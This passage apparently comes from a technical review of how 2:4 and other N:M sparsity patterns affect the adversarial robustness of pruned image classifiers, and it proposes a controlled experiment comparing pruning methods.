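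A stronger attack would probably eliminate the robustness of every network in the table except Robust-ADMM's. Three steps of 2/255 can change a colour value by at most 6/255, so an attack that starts at the original image cannot reach its limit of 8/255. When Ye and colleagues attacked a normally trained ResNet18 with ten steps at the same limit, its accuracy fell from 94.80 percent to zero.

The ImageNet results are no clearer. SR-GKP raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under three-step PGD from 6.7 to 8.1 percent with one set of starting weights, but lowered it from 9.3 to 7.9 percent with another. The highest PGD accuracy, 11.0 percent, came from a filter-pruned network that had lost over 17 points of clean accuracy.

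*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* provides better evidence for grouped kernel pruning, finding that it led to lower operator norms than filter pruning. But nobody appears to have pruned an adversarially trained network this way and tested it with a strong attack.

N:M sparsity, like weight pruning, scatters zeros inside each 3 by 3 kernel. By Zhong and colleagues' score, setting one weight to zero in an otherwise even kernel makes it rougher. This would make N:M sparsity a poor choice if robustness required smooth kernels, but adversarially trained networks usually survive weight pruning better than filter pruning. Adversarial training probably suppresses the harmful sensitivity without relying on the shape of individual kernels.

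### What 2:4 sparsity would probably cost

Everything in this part is inference, since it applies results from other patterns to 2:4 networks.

The earlier comparison of masks showed that the best 2:4 network must do at least as well in training as the best half-width network, so results for half-width networks give a rough lower limit for 2:4 networks.

On CIFAR-10, removing half of a ResNet18's filters lowered robust accuracy by 1.3 points in Ye and colleagues' PGD tests, but by almost seven points with HARP in Piras and colleagues' 2024 benchmark.

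A 2:4 network should fall near the better end of that range. It keeps all its feature maps and has twice as many weights as a half-width network, and 2:4 sparsity tends to lower a layer's largest row sum. It seems likely to lose no more than one or two points on CIFAR-10, about what Sehwag and colleagues measured in 2019 after removing half the weights individually.

However, 2:4 sparsity may offer little advantage over filter pruning on CIFAR-10. In the 2025 S2AP tests, HARP used channel pruning to cut a ResNet18's operations by a factor of four with no loss of robust accuracy, whereas 2:4 sparsity only halves them. A good filter-pruning method may be enough for a modest speedup on an easy dataset.

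Any advantage could be larger on ImageNet, because robust networks have less spare capacity there. A ResNet-50 pruned with HARP kept 90 percent of its robust accuracy after losing 80 percent of its weights, so removing half of them should reduce robust accuracy by less than a tenth.

Clean accuracy alone would make 2:4 sparsity look too favourable. The 2:4 ResNet-50 trained by Zhou and colleagues lost only 0.3 points, and Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cannistraci-Hebb Training with N:M Semi-Structured Sparsity for Pre-Training and Re-Training*, report converting a vision transformer to 2:4 in 100 passes with negligible loss. Robust accuracy can fall faster, as it did in the small sparse networks that Sehwag and colleagues trained from scratch. A small robust network converted to 2:4 could therefore lose a noticeable share of its robustness even when its ordinarily trained counterpart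 loses no accuracy.

This optimism does not extend to patterns such as 1:8 and 1:16, which remove 87.5 and 93.75 percent of the weights in the layers they cover. The closest result for a robust model on ImageNet is for HYDRA with a uniform budget, which lost almost a third of the dense model's robust accuracy at 90 percent sparsity. An N:M network would have the same uniform budget plus a quota in every group, so a 1:8 or 1:16 network on ImageNet would probably lose at least a third of its robust accuracy. Leaving the final layer dense, as Zhou and colleagues did, might recover some of that accuracy, since HARP also protects that layer.

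### A comparison that would decide the matter

The decisive experiment would start from one adversarially trained dense model and prune it with every pattern. The robust ResNet-50 on ImageNet that Zhao and Wressnegger used is a good candidate, with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 as a cheaper trial run. The pruned versions would be:

- 2:4 sparsity, trained with SR-STE and an attack on the sparse copy.
- 2:4 sparsity with learned scores and frozen weights during the mask search.
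- Filter pruning with a uniform budget, and again with HARP's learned budget.
- Grouped kernel pruning and column pruning.
- Unstructured pruning at 50 percent sparsity.

Comparing the pruned networks with a narrower dense network trained from scratch would show whether pruning is worthwhile. The first and last layers should stay dense in every version, so that differences in how the methods treat them don't affect the results.

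The fast versions need equal latency, measured on the same GPU with the same precision, batch size and inference software. In the earlier example, a network spends 80 percent of its time on products that 2:4 makes 1.5 times faster. Suppose that these products are its convolutions, and that filter pruning reduces convolution time with the square of the network's width and the rest of the time in proportion to width. The filter-pruned network then reaches the same speed by losing only 16 percent of its filters, or 25 percent if 2:4 doubled the speed of the convolutions. Matching by operations instead would require removing 29 percent and would make filter pruning look worse than it is. Because narrow layers use a GPU less efficiently, matching latency takes more pruning than this calculation gives, and the right amount has to be found by timing the networks.

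Unstructured pruning can't be matched to the other methods by latency because it brings no speedup at 50 percent sparsity. The experiment should instead include an unstructured network with the same number of nonzero weights as the 2:4 network. The difference between the two would measure how much accuracy is lost to the 2:4 constraint itself.

All versions should get the same adversarial loss, the same number of attack steps and the same total training time, including any mask search. Each should also get the same number of tuning attempts, since a poorly tuned $\lambda$ could make the 2:4 network perform badly. Researchers should choose the final network by its accuracy under PGD on images set aside from the training data, not on the test set.

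The test would use AutoAttack with perturbation limits of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. It would also include smaller and larger limits, because the ranking of weight-pruning methods changed with the limit in the 2024 benchmark. Each pattern needs several runs with different random seeds. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points, five runs per pattern give a standard error of about 0.3 points for the difference between two averages, which is small enough to detect a gap of one point.

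If the 2:4 network were clearly more robust than the equally fast filter-pruned network, it would offer a better combination of speed and robustness. If the two were equally robust, filter pruning would be more practical because it runs on any hardware. Adding 1:8 and 1:16 networks, and comparing each with an unstructured network that has the same number of weights, would show how quickly the N:M quota reduces robustness as sparsity rises.
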